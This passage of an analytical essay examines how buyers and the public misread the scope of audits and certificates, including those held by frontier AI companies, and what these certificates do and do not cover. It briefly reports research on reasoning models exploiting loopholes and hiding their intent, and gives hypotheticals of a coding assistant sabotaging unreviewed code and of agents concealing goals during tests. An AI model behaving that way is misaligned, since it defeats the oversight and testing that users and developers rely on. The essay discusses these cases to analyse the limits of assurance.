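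The rule sets no passing ratio. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guide to the law, confirms that the law requires no action based on the audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

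### What the bias audit leaves out

The required calculations do not measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A program that selected applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1.00 in any large sample, but it would be useless for hiring. A low ratio also does not prove that a test is unfair, since the test may measure a skill that the job requires. A commenter in NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* made this objection before the city adopted the rule, citing professional standards for testing. The commenter predicted that an audit based only on ratios would give "oversimplified, inaccurate and misleading results".

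The auditor also doesn't have to compare applicants by age or disability, only by sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could reject everyone over 50 and still have perfect ratios if it selected applicants at the same rate across those groups. It could also mark down applicants whose disability affects how they speak in a recorded interview, and the required figures wouldn't reveal this. The employer does have to tell applicants how they can request an accommodation under other laws.

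An audit may not describe what happens at a particular employer either, because auditors can combine data from several companies that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this can mislead.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
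| Company B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Combined | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Both companies could publish the combined result if each had given the auditor its own data. A company using the tool for the first time could rely on that result without contributing any data. The published summary must explain where the data came from, so a careful reader could at least learn that the figures were pooled.

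An auditor can go further than the minimum, and readers can learn more from a summary that lists each group's numbers than from a seal or a padlock. But the name "bias audit" is much broader than the required calculations. An applicant who saw only that a tool had been through one could easily assume that someone had checked it for every kind of bias. How often applicants or employers make this assumption is unknown, and the examples above show only where it would be wrong.

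The absence of an audit is also hard to interpret. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and companies largely decide for themselves whether theirs do, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. An employer that posts no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not apply to it, or may be breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The department has since become more aggressive in general (WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

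Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would produce more audits but would not change the required calculations. The department enforces only the duties to have an audit and to notify applicants. A 60-year-old who suspects that a hiring tool rejected her for her age would have to complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights instead, and the published ratios would not help her show age discrimination.

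## Why do buyers and the public read certificates too broadly?

A job applicant may mistake a "bias audit" for a check on every kind of bias because one reassuring fact about a company makes everything else about it look better. Or the applicant may expect auditors to do more than their rules require. The employer may have described the audit in flattering terms, or its purchasing staff may have recorded only that an audit took place. Researchers have run many experiments on how labels affect individuals but have hardly studied how companies read audit reports. Some buyers may also know how little a certificate covers and want it anyway.

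### The halo effect

People who like one thing about a product tend to think better of its other qualities, even unrelated ones. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *The “Fair Trade” Effect* (Schuldt, Muller and Schwarz, 2012) found it in judgments of chocolate. According to the University of Michigan's *Consumers mistake fair-trade foods for lower-calorie*, the researchers told some participants that a fictional company paid cocoa farmers 50 percent more than the market price. Participants judged the chocolate to have fewer calories when it was described as fair trade. In a second study, participants read that a chocolate company treated its workers either well or badly, and at least some thought the good employer's chocolate had fewer calories.

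Farmers' pay doesn't affect calories, so this was a clear mistake. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Food Consumers Confuse Ethical with Healthy* describes both studies as small, with participants from the general public and universities. But other labels have produced similar results. Cornell researchers had found that people thought processed foods were tastier, healthier and lower in calories when they believed the foods were organic, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Ethical claims create health halos, study suggests* (2012).

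The most direct test of whether people read a certificate too broadly comes from the early days of online shopping. The AICPA and its Canadian counterpart had created WebTrust, a seal for online shops whose business and security practices an accountant had examined. It did not cover the quality of the goods. Houston and Taylor (1999), in *Consumer Perceptions of CPA WebTrust SM Assurances*, gave 106 accounting students a case about an online seller. The seal did not make the students more confident in the seller's business and security practices, but it did raise their opinion of its products. Product quality also mattered most to their willingness to buy from a site with the seal.

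The Journal of Accountancy warned its readers that shoppers might make the same mistake and assume the accountant behind the seal guaranteed the goods. If accounting students made this mistake, people with no accounting training could easily make it too.

A halo effect could explain the students' answers, but they may also have reasoned that a shop willing to pay for an accountant's examination would probably sell decent goods. This kind of inference was sound for the US workplaces that were already safer than others when they sought a safety certificate, but wrong for TRUSTe's privacy seal, which attracted worse websites than average. Houston and Taylor's results show that the students read the seal as covering something outside its scope, but don't show why.

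### What people think drug approval means

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs that can have serious side effects or only modest benefits. In a randomized trial with 2,944 US adults, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin tested whether the public knows this (Medical Xpress, *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits*, 2011). They drew the participants at random from a research panel of more than 60,000 households, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah.

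A quarter of the participants believed that the FDA approves only drugs without serious side effects, and more than a third believed that it approves only "extremely effective" drugs. The questions were true or false, so some wrong answers may have been guesses.

These participants overestimated how strict the FDA's standards are, which differs from a scope error because the FDA does examine both benefits and side effects. Another part of the trial came closer to testing for a scope error. The FDA sometimes approves a drug because of its effect on a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. Lower cholesterol, for example, is a surrogate for fewer heart attacks. If a drug's maker has shown only that it lowers cholesterol, a patient who assumes it prevents heart attacks is relying on something the approval did not establish.

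Schwartz and Woloshin asked participants to choose between a cholesterol drug that had reduced heart attacks and one that had only lowered cholesterol. Of those given no explanation, 59 percent chose the drug that had reduced heart attacks, compared with 71 percent of those who had read that surrogate outcomes do not always translate into benefits for patients. In a similar choice between two heartburn drugs, a note that it takes time to establish the safety of new drugs raised the share choosing the older one from 34 to 53 percent. Adding advice on which drug to ask for made no further difference.

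Schwartz and Woloshin randomly assigned participants to read the explanations, so missing information must have caused some of the poorer choices. But the choices were hypothetical, and 29 percent of those who read the explanation still preferred the drug supported only by a surrogate outcome. In a later experiment, Cherla found a similar effect among Americans, whose decisions changed by about 15 percentage points when they learned that the FDA had approved a drug based on an unvalidated surrogate.

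The chocolate studies and the drug trial therefore suggest different causes. People already know that workers' wages don't affect the calories in chocolate. But many people had apparently never heard that regulators approve drugs on surrogate outcomes, and a one-sentence explanation helped them.

### Experiments with labels on AI

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, studied the Digital Trust Label, a real label with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". In a survey, 302 Swiss residents rated their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same systems again as if they had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses such as choosing music. Because everyone rated the systems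 twice, some participants may have guessed that the researchers expected the second rating to be higher.

Scharowski and colleagues asked how much people trusted the AI overall, but not about any particular property the label left out. In their interviews about what the label meant, 11 of 12 people indicated that the security criteria matched what they had in mind, but only two said this about "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment and a ban on price discrimination. A reader could easily misunderstand "reliability" too, because its criteria include keeping the service running, which is different from giving correct answers. Some interviewees noticed that the label included no measure of accuracy and worried that it could encourage "blind trust".

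Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels raise trust at all. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the first, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to evaluate applicants. Those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label rated MyJob almost a point higher on a seven-point scale for statements such as "MyJob is competent". The label had a similar effect on a set of statements that included "MyJob cares about my well-being".

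The higher ratings look like a halo effect, because no certifier could have established that the software cares about anyone. But a "trustworthy AI" label makes such a broad claim that it is hard to say what it excludes, so the participants may simply have believed the label.

Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, used a narrower label that covered only data security and privacy. The 102 participants trusted a smart fridge or voice assistant more when the label showed a higher level of protection. Pfeuffer asked about trust in general, so participants may have been thinking only of their data.

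A second study, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), tested a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness on 100 participants. A better rating raised their trust in a product and the price they would pay for it, but did not improve their opinion of its brand. This is some evidence against a halo effect, but each participant saw 16 invented brands and may not have remembered which label went with which logo.

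*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether people credit a certificate with a property it doesn't cover. In the study, 520 participants imagined investing an inheritance of €100,000 through an online AI adviser called FinBot. One group read that TÜV had certified FinBot's standards and processes, but that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". This group rated FinBot about as dependable as did a group that had read nothing about quality checks (4.45 and 4.43 on a seven-point scale), and did not invest significantly more.

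The certificate group's low rating does not show that the warning prevented a scope error, because Tausch and colleagues had no group that read about the certificate without the warning. A third group read that a mathematical proof guaranteed FinBot's correct functioning, and its average rating was just as low, at 4.41. Participants seem to have given little weight to either kind of assurance.

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. The check participants most wanted was mathematical verification, even though they understood seals for it the least.

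Experience may correct some mistakes. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. It reports that certification raised trust before people used the system, but that the system's reliability mattered much more afterward. Experience can help with properties that users can observe, but a customer may use a product for years without seeing whether its maker protects their data.

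Negative information about one trait can also affect judgments of other traits. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people in which warnings that an AI was sycophantic, or tended to tell users what they want to hear, slightly lowered ratings of its performance and objectivity. The warnings did not change how well participants felt the AI understood them. An AI that flatters its users is probably less objective, so the participants' conclusion was mostly fair.

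None of these AI studies clearly measured whether people take a certificate for one property as evidence of another. To test this, researchers could show some participants a data-security certificate and ask all participants how often they expect the AI to give wrong answers. For now, the best evidence is Houston and Taylor's work with 106 students.

### The expectation gap in auditing

Accountants have argued for decades about the expectation gap, the difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what the auditor undertook to establish. The accounting researcher Porter divided it into three parts, which *Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance* defines. The PIP breast implant case can illustrate them all:

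- **Unreasonable expectations:** The public expects something that auditors cannot reasonably do. A patient might have expected TÜV Rheinland to guarantee that no implant would ever rupture.
- **Deficient standards:** The public expects something reasonable, but the rules do not require it. TÜV did not have to test implants from the factory or, in normal circumstances, make unannounced visits.
- **Deficient performance:** The rules require something, and the public thinks the auditor did it badly. TÜV's auditors did not notice that PIP had nearly stopped buying the approved silicone.

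Porter's division helps to sort complaints about auditors, but a scope error can fall under more than one heading. A woman who believed that TÜV had tested finished implants was mistaken, but it was reasonable to want someone to test them. Explaining the certificate to her would have corrected her belief, but the implants would still not have been tested.

Calling an expectation unreasonable can also be convenient for auditors. Quick, in a review of research on the gap, notes that the profession has blamed it on public misperceptions. That explanation calls for educating the public and lets auditors carry on as before, whereas fixing deficient standards would require them to do more work and accept more liability.

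The accountancy body ACCA uses a different division that separates facts from wishes more clearly. Its knowledge gap covers what people wrongly believe auditors do, its performance gap covers what auditors fail to do properly, and its evolution gap covers how audits ought to change. A scope error belongs to the knowledge gap. ACCA argues for reducing the knowledge gap because the public might otherwise demand changes to parts of the audit that already work.

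*Unraveling the Expectations Gap* (2004) extends the idea beyond financial audits. It proposes a general model for differences between how users and providers see an assurance service, and suggests that these differences matter even more for new services, which providers have to market. Neither this model nor Porter's explains why a particular reader is mistaken. To explain that, we need to know what the reader saw and who wrote it.

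### Who gains from a broad reading?

A seller gains when customers read its certificate broadly. In Scharowski and colleagues' survey, 81 percent of participants preferred an AI with a label to one without. Pfeuffer's participants would pay more for a product with a better rating. A company that can get these benefits from a narrow certificate has little reason to draw attention to the certificate's limits. NetSuite's claims about SAS 70 show how much a seller's wording can differ from an auditor's.

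De Almeida and colleagues also found that a label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one, which gives sellers a reason to prefer labels that list many principles. They found that people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less. Once competitors display labels, a company may therefore feel that it needs one too, and it may choose whichever is cheapest.

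AI companies may find it especially easy to exaggerate. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) points out that developers may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform or overstate their commitment to responsible AI. Outsiders have limited access to the systems, so they struggle to check these claims.

The certifier could correct a seller's exaggerations, but the seller usually pays the certifier. This can lead to lax examinations, and adverse selection makes the problem worse. Being paid by sellers also discourages certifiers, even careful ones, from correcting the public's misunderstanding of what a seal covers. If customers think it covers more than it does, the certifier can charge sellers more for it.

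The risk of being sued gives certifiers a reason to discourage broad readings. The Journal of Accountancy advised accountants to learn about that risk before taking on WebTrust work, and warned that their exposure was global. Mazars stopped its proof-of-reserves work partly because the public had misunderstood it. But a certifier can also protect itself with small print in its terms, as TRUSTe did.

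These incentives explain why so much broad wording exists, but people also misread certificates when nobody is trying to mislead them. For example, most people in Google's survey misread the browser padlock, even though Google had already redesigned it once. The students in Houston and Taylor's study also thought better of the goods without any sales pitch about product quality.

### How a checklist loses the scope

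A company can draw the wrong conclusion from a certificate even if every employee who reads it understands it. Suppose a hospital's purchasing form has a yes-or-no field, under the heading "Data protection", for whether a software supplier has "SOC 2 or equivalent". An analyst receives the reports from CDCK and Prog Leasing and correctly enters "yes" for both, although only Prog Leasing's report covers privacy. A month later, a manager who wants to store patient records sees "yes" for both suppliers and assumes that an auditor has examined the privacy controls of each.

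The analyst did nothing wrong, and the manager's mistake was understandable. The form had no space for the categories, the system boundary or the period, so the manager never saw them. Training employees to understand SOC 2 would not help much unless the hospital also changed its form.

Buyers use checklists because a large company may have hundreds of suppliers, and reading a full SOC 2 report for each could take weeks. A yes-or-no question may be enough for a supplier that handles nothing sensitive, but relying on that answer is risky when the supplier handles patient records.

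Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many buyers open the SOC 2 reports they request, or how many check the scope. The evidence comes from people in the trade, such as Zeltser on SOC 2 and Becky Sharpe, the scholarship administrator, on SAS 70. Both accounts are believable, but neither shows how common the practice is or how often it leads to a bad purchase.

### Buyers who are not deceived

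Sharpe's view that clients were working through a checklist, not misunderstanding SAS 70, fits the work of Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing is often a ritual that provides comfort regardless of what it finds. He later argued that organizations increasingly manage the risk to their own reputations. On this view, a buyer may want a certificate mainly as protection from blame.

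An employee can have a good reason to ask for a certificate that provides no useful information about risk, because it can protect them from blame. For example, two suppliers might each have a 2 percent chance of leaking customers' data this year, but only one has a certificate, and it does not cover the relevant system. If the data leaks, an employee who chose the certified supplier can say that they followed the company's procedure, while one who chose the other supplier may lose their job.

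This account may fit some of the earlier cases, such as the investors whose rules required highly rated securities and the clothing companies that ECCHR accuses of using certificates to avoid liability.

The wish to avoid blame cannot explain the experimental results, however. People who overestimate the calories in chocolate don't need an excuse, and patients who pick the wrong drug bear the consequences themselves. The explanation also depends on other people's judgment, because asking for a certificate protects an employee only if a manager, regulator or court agrees that it was enough. Whoever decides may have misread the certificate's scope, or may be following an industry custom that nobody has examined for years.

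### Telling error from convenience

Mistaken buyers and self-protective ones may ask for the same certificate, but they should behave differently in some situations.

| Observation | If the buyer is mistaken | If the buyer wants protection |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher asks privately what the certificate covers | Names properties outside its scope | Describes the scope correctly, or admits to not having checked |
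| Someone explains the scope before the purchase | Asks for other evidence or changes supplier | Buys anyway |
| The certificate stops counting as a defense | Still wants it | Loses interest |
| The buyer's own money or health is at stake | Makes the same mistake | Looks for better evidence |

Buyers' statements after a disaster are much less useful, because buyers who want to avoid blame have good reason to say they were deceived even if they weren't.

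The drug trial provides the clearest evidence of error, because explaining the approval changed people's choices. The evidence about corporate buyers is weaker and suggests that they rely on certificates more for convenience than out of error. Their response to Gartner's warning about SAS 70 could have helped show which it was, but the AICPA replaced the standard too soon afterward.

A company could run a better test on its own purchasing staff by sending half of them a supplier's SOC 2 report as usual and the other half the same report with a sentence on the front listing what the auditor did not examine. If the second group asked suppliers more questions, clearer wording would be worth adding to every report. If both groups approved the same suppliers, the company would do better to change what it accepts as an excuse.

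## What do the certificates held by frontier AI companies cover?

An analyst filling in a purchasing form that asks only for "SOC 2 or equivalent" could answer "yes" for six large US AI developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which includes xAI, the developer of Grok. For Meta, the analyst might base that answer on the SOC logo on Meta's page about its service for managing virtual-reality headsets.

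### Who holds which certificates

The table shows what is public about the six companies and four schemes. One of the schemes, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), is the US government's program for assessing the security of cloud services that its agencies use. A dash means the company lists nothing for that scheme.

| Company | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | FedRAMP |
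|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial products | Commercial products | Yes, but the announcement names no products | High, for Claude for Government |
| OpenAI | API and business versions of ChatGPT | API and most business versions of ChatGPT | Consumer and business products and models | Moderate, for government versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and the API |
| Google | Gemini for Google Cloud | Gemini for Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | High, for Vertex AI in a government configuration |
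| Meta | SOC logo, for headset management | ISO 27000-series logo, for headset management | – | – |
| Nvidia | Yes, products not named | Yes, products not named | – | – |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok's business plans and the API | Not public | Not public | Applying for High in spring 2026 |

Most of the security certificates cover products for businesses. Anthropic lists its certificates in a help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API that lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI's *Product compliance status*, updated in July 2026, lists eight business products, six of which come under SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard. The consumer version of ChatGPT is not on the list. But OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does cover consumer products, according to the company's *Security & privacy*.

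Some companies disclose very little about their certifications. SpaceXAI advertises SOC 2 reports for Grok's two business plans, but xAI's developer documentation refers customers to a private portal for its other certifications, which they can see only after signing a nondisclosure agreement. NVIDIA's *Security and Compliance* lists more than a dozen schemes without tying most of them to products. NVIDIA also says it designed its "Government Ready" software to meet the relevant FedRAMP High controls, but this is not a FedRAMP authorization. Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments* says that Meta does not train its models on customers' content, but this is a company promise rather than a certification.

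### What the security audits examine

The SOC 2 criteria so far contain little about how AI models behave. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and four of the five categories, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. It omits processing integrity, the category that could have added controls on accuracy.

An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor examines how a company manages risks to its information, including who can access it and whether the company encrypts it. The standard does not require the auditor to ask the model any questions.

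The same portal links to OpenAI's research on misbehavior in reasoning models. The summary says these models "exploit loopholes when given the chance" and that penalizing their "bad thoughts" mostly teaches them to hide their intent. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's SOC 2 report, since a secure system can still be misaligned.

### What FedRAMP examines

FedRAMP has Low, Moderate and High levels, for increasingly sensitive data. FedScoop reported that the Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application, and that xAI will have to meet more than 400 security controls to reach High. OpenAI reached Moderate in April 2026 through a faster route called FedRAMP 20x. OpenAI (2026) described the evidence for it as "Key Security Indicators", automated validation and continuing visibility into how the company runs the service.

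In August 2025 the program began to give priority to some AI services. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions:

- business features such as single sign-on and role-based access
- separation and protection of customers' data
- demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
- availability through a government purchasing schedule
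- readiness for a FedRAMP 20x authorization within two months

None of the conditions concerns how accurate the AI's answers are or what the model does when nobody is checking. In an announcement by GSA (2025), which runs FedRAMP, the agency's deputy administrator described the process in similarly narrow terms, saying that automated validation lets companies "rapidly showcase their security posture".

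The same model can run both inside and outside an authorized service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that the government version of the API offers all the flagship GPT models in the commercial version, but agencies must send their requests to a separate government address. Commercial customers who use the ordinary address get the same models through a service the authorization does not cover. The authorization therefore cannot be a judgment about a model's goals, which are the same at either address.

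New models can also enter an authorized service without a new examination of their behavior. Anthropic's *Claude for government* says its FedRAMP High product usually receives new models shortly after their commercial release. Amazon authorizes each Claude model separately in its government cloud, but under the same cloud security program.

In its FAQ for public-sector customers, Anthropic explains that Claude's models are not themselves FedRAMP authorized because FedRAMP is for cloud services, while models are "software components, not cloud services". Anthropic also explains that Claude for Government is listed in the official marketplace under Palantir, a software company, because the product runs on Palantir's platform, inside the boundary for which Palantir obtained authorization.

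One security certificate can also rely on another. Texas certifies cloud services through its own program, and the description of Claude in the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) twice mentions that Anthropic's production environment has undergone a SOC 2 Type II assessment. A buyer who sees both certificates may count them as independent evidence, although they concern the same hosting, access and data separation.

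### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only scheme of the four that was written for AI. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001, and its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10.

| Clause | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what its AI management system covers and whose needs matter |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set objectives and plan how to assess risks and effects on people |
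| 7. Support | Provide resources, trained staff and documentation |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the assessments and act on them |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving |

An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, covering subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. The company chooses the controls it needs to address its risks, then lists them in a "statement of applicability" and justifies leaving out the others.

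A few of the controls deal with how AI systems behave. One has the company define the methods and criteria it will use to verify and validate its systems, and another has it monitor them in use. But the standard doesn't prescribe a particular test or passing score. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states more broadly that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

Suppose two companies sell coding assistants. The first tests whether its model plants errors when it appears that nobody will review the code, and will not release a model that does so even once in 10,000 attempts. The second tests only speed and offensive language. An auditor might ask why the second company's risk assessment omits sabotage, but if the auditor accepts the company's explanation, both companies can earn the same certificate.

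### Who sets the scope, and what the auditor does

The company also decides what its management system covers. OpenAI's system covers its products and models "in its role as an AI producer and AI provider". That wording leaves out OpenAI's role as a user of AI, so the scope may not include agents that work for its own researchers. An accident with such an agent could matter a great deal to people worried about alignment, even if no customer used the agent.

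The scope of Anthropic's certificate is harder to find. It is not in Anthropic's announcement or in Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register of certificates. Buyers can check the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, describes the audit from the inside. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic. The audit has two stages:

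1. The auditor spends a day or two reviewing policies and documents, to see whether the company is ready.
2. Over one to three weeks, depending on the scope, the auditor interviews staff, observes processes and collects evidence that the company follows the standard.

The company must deal with any failures before it receives the certificate, which lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditor does a shorter review of clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the controls.

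Sigman does not mention the auditor running tests on a model. An auditor could ask for the results of the company's own tests, and might notice if the company had skipped one that its procedures required. The auditor would need different skills and much more time to judge how well those tests detect deception.

The three-year cycle makes sense for a management system, which a company can apply to one model after another. Schellman issued the certificate in January 2025, before some of the models Anthropic now sells existed, so it could not have examined their behavior. The later reviews concern the system for managing those models.

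### Risks to the organization and risks to people

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as products that can hurt people, and it addresses risks to individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that existing international AI standards tend instead to protect the objectives of organizations that use AI.

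For example, if a bank uses AI to screen loan applications and the software wrongly rejects one creditworthy applicant in a hundred, the bank loses a little interest and may never hear a complaint. It could reasonably rate this as a small risk to its business, even though the harm is serious for a family that cannot buy a home as a result.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, as well as the business, but each company decides how much harm is acceptable. The Joint Research Centre wanted standards for the EU AI Act to be more demanding, by setting clear requirements for AI systems and requiring tests, with suitable measures and thresholds, to show that safeguards work.

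### The European standard EN 18286

EN 18286 is a European standard for the quality-management systems of companies that provide AI systems, written to support the AI Act. The European standards body CEN circulated a draft in October 2025, and the formal vote closed on June 11, 2026. CEN's catalog entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gave August 4 as the publication date and marked the standard "Not Harmonized" under the AI Act.

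That label has legal consequences. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). Publication by CEN alone does not create this presumption.

The draft goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 in some ways. It ties "quality" to compliance with the Act, includes explicit requirements on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and covers the reporting of serious incidents. One annex describes how to consult people whose rights an AI system may affect. Another maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company with that certificate could reuse some of its work.

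But EN 18286 is still a standard for an organization's processes, and a company could follow it without an outsider testing its model. It is also mainly for "high-risk" AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The Commission's request for standards excluded the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. EN 18286 would be relevant to Claude or GPT mainly when the model is a component of someone's high-risk system.

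### AIUC-1 tests agents, within limits

AIUC-1, the standard that the AICPA is pairing with SOC 2, comes closer to examining behavior because certification includes adversarial tests of an AI agent. AIUC, a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia do not list it among their certificates.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. In AIUC-1, "safety" mainly concerns what an agent produces, such as offensive content, dangerous advice or answers outside its assigned job. A customer-service agent that refuses to give medical advice would do well on this measure, but that result would be little evidence of whether the agent has goals of its own that it hides during tests.

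Zeltser also warns that a company can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains with documents alone. The technical tests may therefore focus on other areas, such as whether an attacker can trick the agent into taking an unauthorized action. Zeltser advises buyers to ask what testing supports the safety controls.

As with SOC 2, the seller has considerable control over the scope of an AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which of its products count as agents and which to submit. It also picks the auditor. If a certificate covers "the agent" without specifying the model version and the tools the agent can use, it may not apply to the product a customer buys. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so customers have to ask for the latest quarterly test results.

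AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it with credit ratings, where the companies being rated pay the agencies. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. This gives AIUC an incentive to be careful that TRUSTe never had, but only about losses that the insurance covers. An insurer has little reason to look for a hidden goal in an agent if that goal is unlikely to lead to a claim while the policy lasts.

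### How companies describe ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is the certificate that companies connect most closely with AI safety. In January 2025, Anthropic (2025) said that its certificate provided "independent validation that we have implemented a comprehensive framework" for dealing with AI risks. Certification establishes nearly that much, but it doesn't establish that the framework is comprehensive, because the company chooses the framework's scope and many of its controls.

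Anthropic then listed key elements of the framework, among them "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The phrase describes Anthropic's own testing. Schellman would have checked that Anthropic had a process for testing its systems and followed it. A hurried reader could easily conclude that Schellman had verified that the systems behave as their developers intend, which is close to the definition of alignment.

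Anthropic also said in the announcement that the certification "builds on" its existing work, including a training method meant to help models "operate in alignment with human values". It did not claim that Schellman had examined whether the method worked, or say what Schellman had left out.

Anthropic's later wording is broader. On its Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, the company lists certifications among the techniques it may use to assess and reduce "catastrophic and non-catastrophic risks". It says they provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks" and gives ISO/IEC 42001 as the example. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy its framework for managing potential catastrophic risks from models. A reader could infer that a certifier had validated that policy, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone would not show that.

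Anthropic links the list to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The certificate is one of nine items on the list, which also includes tests for deception and evaluations by outside groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic does not offer the certificate as a substitute for testing models.

Google made a stronger claim about its products. In *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, Manfra (2024), Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, wrote that the certificate gives customers further assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". But a certifier that examined Google's management system would have had no such standards to judge the services against.

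IBM also blurred the distinction between certifying a company's processes and certifying its models. It announced certification for the management system behind its Granite models, then said in the next sentence that the certification "applies to IBM Granite language models". That wording could lead a customer to think that someone had certified the models themselves.

The certifier EY CertifyPoint (2026) is more cautious. It states on Google's ISO 9001 certificate that it does not mean to express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization", and it forbids Google to use the certificate to label products or services. Manfra described a different certificate, but both are for management systems, and a similar notice would fit either one.

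Marketing to the government can be just as broad. Anthropic introduces its FedRAMP High product under the heading "Safe to deploy and fast to approve". An official who handles security approvals will probably take "safe" to mean secure, but a manager in another department might take it to mean that Claude can be trusted with the work.

### How others repeated the news

Trade publications seem to have done little checking of their own. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs to Achieve ISO* repeated Anthropic's hope that the certificate would further assure the public of its commitment to safety.

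*Claude & Co. Secure ISO Certificate* (2025), an article on a smaller site, has a headline that reads in part "Sets New Standard for AI Security", referring to Anthropic, although ISO/IEC 42001 is about managing AI in general. The article's web address is in German, which uses *Sicherheit* for both safety and security, so translation may explain the headline better than a misreading of the certificate does.

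TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack*, an anonymous buyers' guide, lists Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate under "security compliance", next to SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. It marks the entry "verified" but cites Anthropic's own announcement, which names no products. A buyer who relied on the guide would learn that the certificate exists but not which products it covers, and might treat it as evidence about data protection.

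### Has anyone taken these certificates as evidence of alignment?

There is no documented case of a buyer, investor or official treating one of these certificates as evidence that a model is aligned. The company statements show that a broad reading is possible, and sometimes convenient for the seller, but not that anyone made a decision because of it.

Sigman reports that Microsoft requires some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The requirement makes sense if Microsoft wants to know whether a supplier has a system for managing AI. It would be a scope error only if Microsoft then assumed from the certificate that the supplier's models were well behaved, and nothing suggests that it did.

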